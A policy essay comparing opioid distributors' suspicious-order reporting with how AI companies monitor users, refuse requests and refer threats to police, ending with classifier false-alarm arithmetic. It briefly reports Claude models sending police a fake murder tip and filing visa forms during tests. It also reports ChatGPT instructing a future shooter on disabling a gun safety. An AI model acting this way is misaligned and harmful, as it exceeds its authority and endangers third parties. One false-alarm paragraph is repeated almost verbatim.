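Huntington and Cabell County sued the three distributors in 2017 for creating a public nuisance, which under West Virginia law means an act or condition that unlawfully harms or inconveniences an indefinite number of people. They asked for about $2.5 billion to pay for fifteen years of treatment, prevention and related services. By then, more than a tenth of the area's nearly 150,000 residents were or had been addicted to opioids, and the county's rate of fatal overdoses had risen from 16.6 per 100,000 people in 2001 to 213.9.

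After a trial with 70 witnesses, District Judge David Faber ruled for the distributors in July 2022. He accepted their core defense that doctors acting in good faith had decided how many opioids patients needed, pharmacies with valid registrations had ordered them, and the distributors had delivered them. The companies had compliance teams, visited pharmacies and blocked every order they identified as suspicious. They had also shown their monitoring programs to DEA, which raised no objection to the design. Faber held that distributors had to guard only against supplying pharmacies that were essentially part of the illegal market, and he found no evidence that these distributors had supplied any such pharmacy.

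The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, threw out that judgment on October 28, 2025. Judge Keenan's opinion in *Cabell County Commission v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025) holds that the duty applies to every order, even one from a legitimate pharmacy. She reasoned that much of the damage is done by the time a pharmacy has become part of the illegal market, and that reporting is meant to warn DEA earlier.

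Keenan drew on documents that Faber had largely passed over. Each distributor set a monthly limit on each pharmacy's purchases of a drug and held any order that reached it. AmerisourceBergen averaged a pharmacy's orders over the previous four months and multiplied by three. A pharmacy that averaged 5,000 tablets a month would have a limit of 15,000. If it then ordered just under 15,000 for four months, its limit would rise to almost 45,000 without the distributor holding any of its orders. Cardinal averaged the orders of pharmacies of similar size and multiplied by four, which at least kept a pharmacy from raising its own limit by ordering more.

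Some orders exceeded even these generous limits, and the distributors reported few of them. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen recorded 775 orders over the limit from one Cabell County pharmacy and reported 16. All three companies also raised limits often. AmerisourceBergen warned some pharmacies that they were nearing their limits so that they could ask for an increase and avoid reports to DEA. Some McKesson employees called their company's increases "almost automatic". McKesson appears to have raised one pharmacy's limit by about 30% because the pharmacy was marketing its opioid business to doctors, including one who later lost his license for overprescribing.

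Raising a limit did not explicitly break any DEA regulation, as Keenan acknowledged, but it meant that staff would examine fewer orders. DEA never prescribed a formula for the limits. The distributors chose their own formulas, then raised the resulting limits when those limits began to flag orders.

The distributors could also have examined prescribers as well as pharmacies. The top 1% of prescribers in Cabell County accounted for more than 40% of opioid doses in a given year. Two doctors together prescribed more than 24 million doses over about two decades, and one pharmacy had named both in a list it sent AmerisourceBergen of frequent prescribers of troublesome drugs. An expert testified that the distributors had access to data that would have revealed such doctors, and the companies did not dispute this.

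The appeals court sent the case back without finding the distributors liable, so that Faber could decide, under the correct reading of the law, whether they had acted unreasonably and whether their conduct had caused the harm. The plaintiffs may still lose on causation. Holland & Knight (2025) summarizes a critique by the defense lawyer Eric Alexander, who argues that serious gaps remain between the shipments and the harm, and that the appeals judges showed too little deference to the trial judge's findings. The unreported orders prove that the companies failed to warn DEA, but not what DEA would have done with a warning or how many fewer pills would have reached the street.

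The two sides disagree about what the appeal decided. On January 30, 2026, the distributors told the district court that the ruling left that court's factual findings intact, according to Mealey's *Parties Debate State Of Public Nuisance Opioid Case After Remand By 4th Circuit* (2026). By early March, each side was accusing the other of misreading the ruling, according to Mealey's *Parties Say Other Side In Public Nuisance Opioid Case Gets 4th Circuit Opinion Wrong* (2026). No new judgment appears to have followed, nine years after the suit began.

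Other courts have split on whether nuisance law covers the sale of a legal drug. The highest courts of Oklahoma and Ohio have rejected such claims, with Ohio's court relying on a state statute. The Fourth Circuit put the question to West Virginia's highest court, which declined in 2025 to answer it, so the federal judges had to predict how that court would rule. A Baltimore jury awarded the city about $266 million against McKesson and Cencora in 2024, and the judge cut the award to about $52 million in 2025.

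### The federal suit against Cencora

The national settlement did not cover claims by the federal government. On December 29, 2022, the Justice Department sued AmerisourceBergen and two subsidiaries for failing to report suspicious orders, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AmerisourceBergen sued again for alleged opioid violations*. The government alleged that they had left hundreds of thousands of these orders unreported since 2014, and that AmerisourceBergen had deliberately changed the monitoring system at one of its units.

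In November 2023 Judge Jerry Pappert removed a large part of the case by ruling that the government could seek penalties only for failures to report after October 2018, when Congress wrote the duty into the statute (Insurance Journal, 2023). The regulation had required reports since 1971, but under his ruling a distributor that broke it before October 2018 did not owe a civil penalty for the missing report. DEA could still act against the distributor's registration. Apparently nobody had tested this question in court before, since Cardinal, McKesson and Walgreens all paid settlements instead.

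Cencora answered the suit by blaming DEA, which it said had failed to use registration and manufacturing quotas against opioid misuse. It also relied on Faber's 2022 ruling, which no longer stands. The federal case appears to be unresolved in late 2026. Shareholders had separately sued the company's directors and officers for billions of dollars for failing to oversee its opioid sales. The shareholders agreed to a proposed settlement in August 2025, their lawyers at Prickett Jones (2025) announced.

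### DEA's share of the failure

The distributors' complaint about quotas has some merit. DEA raised the national production quota for oxycodone from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. Deaths from prescription opioids were rising for most of that time. DEA made only small reductions until 2017, when it cut the quota by 25%. The 2026 quota of about 50,000 kilograms is roughly a third of the peak.

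But a distributor can't tell from a national quota whether a particular pharmacy needs its order. Even if DEA was wrong about the total, a distributor could still be wrong to triple its shipments to one store. The rising quota helps explain where the pills came from, but it is weaker as an excuse for failing to report.

DEA was also poorly equipped to use the reports it received. The Inspector General found that field offices did not upload their reports, so DEA's early central database held reports from only 8 of the about 1,400 companies that had to file them. When the auditors asked for the field offices' reports, DEA couldn't find them.

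GAO examined the problem a few months later and found that some DEA field offices kept reports on paper in accordion folders. DEA had received at least 1.5 million reports electronically since 2014, but its staff rarely used them to find new cases. GAO asked officials at several of the 23 field offices whether a report had been the main reason for opening a criminal investigation in the past year. Officials at two offices said this had happened between one and three times each, officials at three said it hadn't happened, and those at one didn't know.

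Officials described two main problems to GAO. Many reports gave no grounds for the suspicion, and many were based on a fixed threshold, so investigators learned only that a pharmacy had exceeded a number chosen by its supplier. One field office said the reports from one company, which had visited its customers and included what it found, were "spot on" and always worth following up. The same office had little use for reports that gave only a threshold.

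DEA did little automated analysis of its own data either. Each quarter it used an algorithm to compare large purchases with the local population, but it did not routinely scan transactions for signs of diversion. Its performance measures counted penalties, inspections and outreach events, so DEA could not tell whether the reports or the transaction data had reduced diversion.

Some of this has improved. The new database requires a reason for each report, though distributors can choose from four options without adding an explanation. GAO has closed all four of its 2020 recommendations as implemented. DEA introduced new analytical software in 2021, and a portal that sends leads to investigators. It also fixed the faults GAO had found in its lookup tool for distributors.

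Two recommendations to DEA remained open at the end of 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Annual Report to Congress on Outstanding GAO and OIG Recommendations* (2026). In 2015, GAO asked DEA to give distributors more guidance on monitoring and reporting. In 2019, the Inspector General asked it to require that all suspicious order reports go to headquarters. DEA planned to finish both in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026, but it has still not published a final rule on suspicious orders.

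Investigators also had trouble acting on what they knew. Headquarters gave field offices an annual list of routine inspections and judged them on whether they completed it. One manager's team obtained the surrender of 134 registrations in an operation against pharmacies that dispensed large amounts of pills. She told the Inspector General that her superiors did not appreciate the work because it wasn't on the list. A registrant that lost its registration could also reapply the next day. In a letter quoted by HSToday, two members of Congress cited news reports that DEA headquarters had begun delaying and blocking cases against wholesalers.

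### The 2016 law and the fall in suspensions

DEA's use of its strongest sanction collapsed in the same period. The Inspector General counted the immediate suspension orders and the orders to show cause that DEA issued to registrants of all kinds, including doctors and pharmacies:

| Fiscal year | Immediate suspensions | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
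| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

Many people blamed Congress, which passed the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act in April 2016. DEA must show "imminent danger" before it suspends a registrant, and the act defined this as a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that death, serious injury or drug abuse will occur unless the agency acts at once. The law also lets a registrant facing revocation submit a plan to correct its faults.

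Joseph Rannazzisi, who had run DEA's diversion office, told *The Washington Post* and *60 Minutes* in 2017 that the law had crippled the agency. DEA's chief administrative law judge, John Mulrooney, argued in the *Marquette Law Review* that the new test made it almost impossible to suspend a distributor. A distributor is several steps from any overdose, and the harm from its past shipments has usually happened before DEA can prove it. The law's sponsors said they wanted to protect patients' access to medicine and give companies a clear standard. Tom Marino, the bill's chief House sponsor, withdrew as the nominee for White House drug policy director within days of the news reports.

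The table shows that the law can't have caused the collapse, because suspensions fell from 59 to 5 before Congress passed it. The Inspector General found other explanations. DEA had issued many of the earlier suspensions during two large operations against Florida clinics and pharmacies, and those operations ended in 2012. In Cardinal's court challenge that year, the judge first blocked the suspension because DEA had not presented all its evidence. He let it proceed after seeing the rest, but criticized the agency for cutting corners. A DEA manager said that suspensions slowed afterward. DEA's investigators and lawyers also worked badly together, and a former acting head of the agency said their relations had historically been "toxic".

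It is harder to tell whether the law kept suspensions from recovering. The Inspector General thought it was too early to judge. DEA's former acting head, Robert Patterson, said the law mainly required investigators to hand over evidence quickly, since harm from a year earlier would no longer count as an imminent threat. This is a serious obstacle to suspending distributors, because the Inspector General found that DEA often had to wait a full year for complete ARCOS data. By then, a pattern of shipments might be too old to justify a suspension.

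### Whether enforcement reduced diversion or deaths

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of suspicious order reports separately from other measures. The best evidence about enforcement comes from Florida, where DEA issued 65 of its 142 immediate suspensions in fiscal years 2010 to 2012. The state also passed laws against "pill mills", clinics that sold prescriptions to almost anyone who could pay, and police raided many of these clinics.

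In *Opioid Overdose Deaths and Florida's Crackdown on Pill Mills* (2016), Alene Kennedy-Hendricks and colleagues compared monthly overdose deaths in Florida from 2003 to 2012 with those in North Carolina, which had no similar crackdown. They used earlier trends in both states to estimate how many people would have died in Florida without the crackdown. By their estimate, it prevented 1,029 deaths from prescription opioids in 34 months.

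This is good evidence that cutting the supply can save lives, at least for a time. It can't separate the effect of suspending distributors from the effects of the raids, the new laws or the clinic closures, because all of these happened together. The result also depends on the single comparison state being a fair guide to Florida. The data end in 2012, just before illegal fentanyl spread.

Later studies found that many users moved to other drugs after August 2010, when the maker of OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, made the tablets harder to crush and inject. The new tablet cut the supply of a widely abused drug everywhere at once, which makes the effect easier to measure, although it was not an enforcement measure. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Liccardo Pacula, 2018) compared states by how common OxyContin misuse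 had been before the change, and found that heroin deaths then rose faster in the states with more misuse. It estimated that the new tablet explained up to 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths since 2010.

William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power reached a similar conclusion in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019). They looked for the month in which trends changed, and found that opioid consumption stopped growing in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb in September, most steeply where heroin and prescription opioids had both been easy to get. They also found that the combined death rate did not fall, because each prescription opioid death prevented was offset by a heroin death.

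Fentanyl made the substitution deadlier. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reports that the rate of overdose deaths from synthetic opioids other than methadone, a group that is mostly fentanyl, grew by 71% a year from 2013 to 2017. The Inspector General gives the same figure for all opioids, which can't be right, because it would mean more than an eightfold rise in four years, while total opioid deaths roughly doubled. Overdose deaths from all drugs kept rising after DEA cut its quotas, from about 70,000 in 2017 to about 108,000 in 2022.

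This does not mean that distributors should have kept supplying pill mills. By 2010 a large number of people already depended on opioids, and cutting off their supply without offering treatment pushed many of them toward heroin, which was more dangerous. The same enforcement ten years earlier could have done more good and less harm, because fewer people might have become addicted and gone looking for heroin.

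### What an AI reporting law could learn

Delay would be an even greater problem for AI. Rochester's chief executive was sentenced about six years after the sales at issue, and Huntington's suit is still undecided after nine years. AI companies replace their models within months, so a penalty that slow would concern a model nobody had used for years. A regulator would need to act quickly, but the suspension record suggests that it shouldn't rely on the power to shut companies down. A judge will hesitate to close a warehouse that supplies hospitals, and would probably hesitate to switch off a model with millions of lawful users. Smaller sanctions would be easier to use. A regulator could order a company to repair a faulty classifier by a fixed date, or to turn off one dangerous function until the classifier is fixed.

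The law would also have to state the penalty for failing to report. Pappert's ruling excluded almost five years of alleged failures from the government's penalty claims because the duty was in a regulation and not yet in the statute. A voluntary commitment or a regulator's guidance would be even weaker than a regulation.

AI companies could raise their limits as the distributors did, and it would be harder to notice. If a misuse classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 and the company raises the threshold for flagging from 0.8 to 0.9, the number of flags falls even though users are asking for the same things. A rule could require the company to record each change, the reason for it, and how many requests it flagged before and after. This would be better than banning changes, which would make classifiers worse because a company may have a good reason to raise the threshold, such as too many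 false positives. The Huntington plaintiffs could show what AmerisourceBergen had done because the company kept records of its limits and of the orders that exceeded them.

A government should also decide who will read the reports before it makes them compulsory. OpenAI made about 200 police referrals in a quarter, few enough for people to read one by one. If a law punished companies for failing to report but left the definition of suspicion vague, they would have good reason to report far more, and the recipient could end up with a digital version of DEA's accordion folders. DEA's investigators valued reports that explained what the company had found when it looked into the customer. AI companies could do the same by including the relevant messages, what the user seemed to want and what the company had already checked. The recipient could then record what came of each referral, which DEA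 did not do with its reports.

A user whom one AI company bans can try another or download an open-weight model, much as people who lost access to pills turned to street dealers for heroin. The comparison is imperfect because addiction drove many of those people to find a substitute, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about poisons out of anger or curiosity may give up after a refusal. Reporting that person would prevent little harm. A determined attacker will look elsewhere, so reporting one would help only if somebody acted before the attacker found another model.

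## What AI companies flag, refuse and report

No general law in the United States seems to require an AI company to report a customer who may be planning violence. Each company writes its own test for when to call the police and applies it in private. The exception is child sexual abuse material, which federal law has long required online services to report.

### The tests the companies have published

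OpenAI monitors what users write and how they behave. It uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. In the most serious cases, investigators rate the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts advise on difficult cases. A case can meet the company's test of imminent and credible risk even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date.

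OpenAI has not published the structured criteria and has released few figures. On October 30, 2026, it disclosed the more than 200 police referrals it made in the third quarter and said referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo pointed out that the company did not name the countries or agencies that received the referrals, or give the number of arrests or any figure for an earlier quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) noted that OpenAI also gave no count of banned accounts or ended chats. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including any of these numbers.

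OpenAI announced milder measures in the same post. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). All users will get less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. Pausing an account makes sense on much weaker evidence than a referral does, because a mistaken referral can get an innocent person jailed, while a mistaken pause is a nuisance.

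Anthropic's public policy is not to give user data to governments without valid legal process, unless it believes that there is an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death and that prompt disclosure may avert it. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, quotes this policy and explains that an automated system alerts human reviewers to messages above a certain level of risk, and the reviewers decide whether to contact the police.

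Google's policy on government requests similarly allows the company to give an agency information if it reasonably believes that this can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Its examples include bomb threats and school shootings. The policy covers Google's services generally, and Google does not seem to publish a separate count of referrals from its Gemini chatbot. All three companies' policies allow them to call the police but do not commit them to doing so in any defined case.

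### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence. OpenAI's automated tools flagged the account, and the human reviewers who read the chats were alarmed. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarized by The Decoder, and several urged the company's leaders to do so. OpenAI banned the account, but its leaders decided not to tell the police.

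The user opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. Dupré adds in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that OpenAI's customer service had encouraged other banned users to do the same.

In February 2026, about eight months after the ban, the user killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed a teacher and five students aged 12 and 13 at the secondary school in the town of Tumbler Ridge, and wounded more than two dozen other people. The *Journal* revealed the earlier flag within weeks. On April 24 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Four days later the company published its account of how it handles violent users, without mentioning Tumbler Ridge. Seven lawsuits by victims' families became public the next day.

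The rule OpenAI had described in 2025 helps explain the decision. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, a reviewer could report a user who posed an "imminent threat to others". An attack eight months away is hard to call imminent, so the leaders may have been applying the rule as written. The version OpenAI published in April 2026 keeps the word "imminent" but requires less evidence of a worked-out plan, which makes a referral more likely in a similar case. A reviewer would still have to decide whether violent scenes with no target or date amount to a credible threat.

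OpenAI's response resembles a familiar failure among drug distributors. A distributor that dropped a pharmacy without telling the DEA protected itself but left the pharmacy free to find another supplier, and the user OpenAI banned didn't even need to find another AI provider.

Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. The police said afterward that officers had been to the home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there that were later returned to their owner. A report from OpenAI would have reached people who could combine it with that history, as the Masters court expected DEA to do with a distributor's basic information. But the police might also have read violent stories with no stated plan, visited again and left.

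The decision also looks easier in hindsight than it was. Many people write violent scenes in ChatGPT and never hurt anyone, and OpenAI's reviewers had to judge this user without knowing what would follow.

### Anthropic's referrals

Two referrals by Anthropic became public in the autumn of 2026. In one, a Claude user claimed on a Friday afternoon in August to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told *The San Francisco Standard* that he had been joking, and by September 4 he had not been arrested or charged. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) gives this timeline.

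Early on September 26, a woman in Florida told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, employees read them, and the company told the police, who arrested her at home. Prosecutors charged her with making written threats, a crime that carries up to 15 years in prison in Florida. According to the sheriff, quoted in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

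The Florida case was at least the third Claude conversation to reach the police since August, according to Downing's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* (2026). In another case, Anthropic gave a user's messages and personal data to the FBI after he threatened its headquarters. Police in South Korea visited him and found nothing dangerous, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) says the company filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats made in Claude chats, and the company identified users even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible.

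Anthropic had good reason to be nervous. Days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in its lobby who said an executive would be killed. But a company has an interest in reporting threats against itself that it lacks when the target is a stranger, so Anthropic's record on such threats may be a poor guide to how it would treat a case like Tumbler Ridge.

Brinsa complains that outsiders can't see who decides whether to report a conversation, how quickly they decide, what threshold they use, or what happens to conversations that fall below it. This matters because four days passed between the San Francisco threat and the call to the police, which is a long time if the company thought the danger was imminent. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet.

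A company could publish the number of cases reviewed, the number referred and the usual delay without helping anyone evade detection. There is an argument for keeping exact thresholds secret, since users who knew them could stay just below them. DEA is vague about thresholds too, but a distributor can challenge the agency's judgment in court, as Masters did, while a user has no comparable way to challenge a referral.

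### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

Federal law treats child sexual abuse material differently. An online service that learns of an apparent offense must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). A large service that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offense and $1 million for a later one. A report may include the material itself and information about the user and the child, according to OpenAI, and NCMEC reviews the report before sending it to the police.

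OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* shows that the company filed 126,597 of these reports between January and June 2026. That is about 700 a day, compared with roughly two police referrals a day for violence in the third quarter. Fewer users are involved than reports, because OpenAI may file several reports about one person or one image and also counts follow-up reports.

The legal duty explains some of this gap, but reviewers also have to make a different kind of judgment about threats. An abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, so a reviewer usually doesn't need to know what the user intends to do next, while a reviewer who reads a threat has to predict whether the user means it. A mandatory violence report would therefore resemble a suspicious order report more than a CyberTipline report, because it would also depend on a guess about what happens later.

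#### A duty to report without a duty to search

The statute explicitly does not require a service to monitor its users or search for illegal material, only to report what it finds. OpenAI searches anyway, and in November 2026 it released an image classifier that it estimates would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as much abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

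This odd arrangement stems from the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company reads a user's messages for its own reasons and gives them to the police, the police can generally use what the company saw. If the government makes the company search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. The search would then usually require a warrant, and a court could exclude the evidence if the search violated the Fourth Amendment.

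In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to railroads that tested workers for drugs under federal regulations. It treated the tests as government searches but upheld them because impaired railroad workers are dangerous. A law requiring AI companies to scan every conversation would need a similar justification, and reading the private writing of millions of people not suspected of anything is harder to defend than testing railroad crews after a crash.

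In two cases about email, appeals courts compared what the government had opened with what the company had already examined. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software recognized one of four images attached to an email and sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened all four. The federal appeals court in Denver held that NCMEC was acting as part of the government or as its agent, and that its analyst had searched further than AOL had. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four images to known illegal files, but no Google employee opened them before an investigator did. The appeals court in San Francisco held that the investigator had needed a warrant. Other appeals courts have been more willing to let investigators open matched files without one.

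This makes human review legally useful for AI companies as well as sensible. If employees have already read the messages they send to the police, officers who read them are not searching further than the company did.

The drug rule has no such gap, because a distributor breaks the law by not looking for suspicious orders. This duty is easier to justify than a duty to search chats, because a pharmacy's order is a business record that the distributor already holds, and both parties accepted inspections when they registered. A chat can be closer to a letter or a diary. Courts have protected the contents of email, and although they have not settled how far that protection covers conversations with AI, a law that copied the drug rule word for word would invite a constitutional challenge.

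Copying the child-abuse rule would avoid most of this risk, but a company that has to report only what it finds can reduce its obligations by looking less. In 2023, NCMEC received more than 30 million reports from Meta's services, about 1.5 million from Google and 267 from Apple. These differences depend at least as much on how hard each company looks, and how much of its service it can read, as on how many offenders use it.

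### What the police can do with the reports

NCMEC received about 36 million reports in 2023, and the police have struggled with the volume. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford University interviewed people at technology companies, NCMEC and police forces. Officers said they couldn't reliably pick out the reports most likely to lead to a child in danger. Many reports lacked basic details, and some left out whether anyone at the company had looked at the file. DEA's field offices had the same complaint about suspicious order reports that gave only a threshold.

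The Stanford researchers found that search law made this harder to fix. NCMEC was wary of telling companies what to look for, because a court might then treat the companies as government agents. DEA can tell distributors exactly what it wants without that worry, but it has rarely done so.

In 2024 Congress extended how long companies must preserve reported material from 90 days to a year, partly because investigators often could not get to a report before the 90 days ran out. A report read a year late may still help in a case about stored images, but a warning about a shooting would come too late to prevent it.

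Much less is known about how the police handle referrals for violence. Two or three a day from OpenAI would not overwhelm the FBI, but the cases may end up with a small local force or one abroad. The referral that OpenAI gives as an example of success went from the company to the FBI, then to Brazil's justice ministry, and then to police in the state of Espírito Santo.

Staff at the companies are also overstretched. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. The law can influence what staff look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that before 2025, OpenAI's investigators concentrated on fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse, and were not yet searching for signs of self-harm or distress.

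### Reporting a customer and reporting an incident

Several laws already require AI companies to report incidents, meaning failures or dangerous behavior involving their own models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires large developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

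In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had sent the police a false tip about a murder and filed visa forms during tests. The White House now requires companies to disclose such behavior, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's disclosure was an incident report about its models' behavior, whereas it was reporting a customer when it told the Florida police about its user.

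A company has an incentive to report too few of its own incidents, because each report exposes a mistake it made. But it may report too many customers, especially if the law penalizes failure to report, because a mistaken report mostly harms someone else. Suspicious order reports concern customers, so they are a poor model for incident reporting.

A single conversation can call for both kinds of report. Dupré reports that before the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the alleged gunman asked ChatGPT how to switch off his weapon's safety, and the chatbot gave him detailed instructions. In the Brazilian case, the police accused a farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his questions, without ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI did leave out the answers, the police could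 not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him, and the company had omitted the part that might embarrass it. A reporting law should require companies to provide both sides of the conversation.

### Laws and proposals at the end of 2026

In the United States, federal law allows but does not require a communications service to give the police a user's messages if the service believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In 2015, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Richard Burr proposed requiring online services to report any "terrorist activity" they learned about, a rule modeled on the reporting duty for child abuse. Technology companies and civil-liberties groups objected that the term was too vague and that the requirement would flood the authorities with reports about lawful speech. Senator Ron Wyden added that companies might stop looking for such material, since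 ignorance would protect them from penalties. The proposal failed, and Congress does not seem to have passed anything like it since.

Most state laws on chatbots take a different approach. California's SB 243, also from 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also send the state anonymous yearly figures on how often they direct users to crisis services.

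On December 3, 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies asking for five safeguards. The 21 signatories included all five New York City district attorneys. They want human reviewers to check high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They also want a "crisis protocol" that a user cannot undo by claiming to be role-playing. The group complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police when a user indicates a plan to harm others. The letters have no legal force, which suggests that the prosecutors know of no duty they could enforce.

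Courts might be the first to create a duty to alert the authorities. The Tumbler Ridge families accuse OpenAI of failing to do so, and Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of the company over the university shooting, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Faces New Scrutiny Over Missed Police Alerts*. A loose precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats, while an AI company may have only an email address and a few pages of text.

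Canadian law allowed but did not require OpenAI to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge user in June 2025. The federal privacy statute lets a business disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. Canada, like the United States, requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material, but it appears to have no equivalent duty in force for violent chats.

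The European Union comes closest to a general duty to report. Under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, a hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. The act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, so it too separates the duty to report from a duty to search. It isn't settled whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting. OpenAI does file reports under the act, and its *Transparency Report 2025* covers both ChatGPT and ChatGPT's search feature.

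### The privacy objection and the replies

Civil-liberties critics worry first that referrals will make people less candid. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and those who most need to talk about violent thoughts may stop if they expect a reviewer to read them. Defenders of referrals reply that these conversations were never fully private. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that contractors and employees already read some ChatGPT conversations, including sensitive personal details, to improve the models. The reply is weak because one intrusion doesn't excuse another, and someone who reads a chat to improve a product does not normally send police to the user's home.

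Critics also object that referrals bypass judges. Police normally need a warrant to get the contents of a conversation, and OpenAI can reject a faulty request. OpenAI says it received ten emergency requests from governments in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. In the first half of 2026 it received 28. But in the third quarter alone it volunteered information more than 200 times. The best reply is that a warrant can take too long when someone is about to be killed, which is why the law has an emergency exception. That argument weakens as the danger becomes less immediate, and it would not support a duty to report every suspicious question about chemistry or computer security.

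A mistake mainly harms the user. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody before a court released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. The restrictions suggest that the court still saw some risk, so his case may not have been a mistake, but he was detained without a conviction. Companies can reply that the police and the courts decide whom to detain. But companies can't be sure that every country's police will treat a user fairly, and the FBI may pass a referral to officers the company has never dealt with.

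Users can appeal a ban at OpenAI, but nobody can withdraw a referral once the police have it. Canada's privacy law partly addresses this problem by requiring a business that uses the emergency exception to inform the person in writing without delay. A reporting law for AI could adopt that rule and allow a short postponement when notice would endanger someone or ruin an investigation. Users could then correct misunderstandings, and companies would have to answer for referrals that users currently don't see.

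## The cost of false alarms

Suppose an AI service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its misuse classifier catches 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but a classifier with such low error rates would be a good one.

Suppose a classifier screens 100 million requests a day, 100 of which are dangerous. It catches 90 of the dangerous requests but also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,900, or about 100,000. Its precision is therefore 90 divided by 100,090, or about 0.09%, and a reviewer would have to read about 1,100 flagged requests, on average, to find a dangerous one.

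The low precision comes mostly from the base rate. If 10,000 of the 100 million requests were dangerous, the same classifier would catch 9,000 of them and still raise about 100,000 false alarms, so precision would be about 8%. The company can't choose how many dangerous requests it receives, but it can reduce false alarms by making the classifier less sensitive, which would miss more real cases, or by checking the flagged requests again.

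Suppose a second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, so a harmless request that the first check wrongly flagged is no more likely than any other to be wrongly flagged by the second. After both checks, 81 of the 90 dangerous requests and about 100 of the 100,000 false alarms are still flagged. Precision rises from 0.09% to about 45%, but 19 dangerous requests a day now get through instead of 10.

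The two checks are probably not independent, because both usually examine the same text. If the first check flags a toxicology student's question about nerve agents because it resembles an attacker's, the second is likely to flag it for the same reason. If the second check confirms a tenth of the false alarms, 10,000 remain and precision is 0.8%, and if it confirms half, precision falls to 0.16%.

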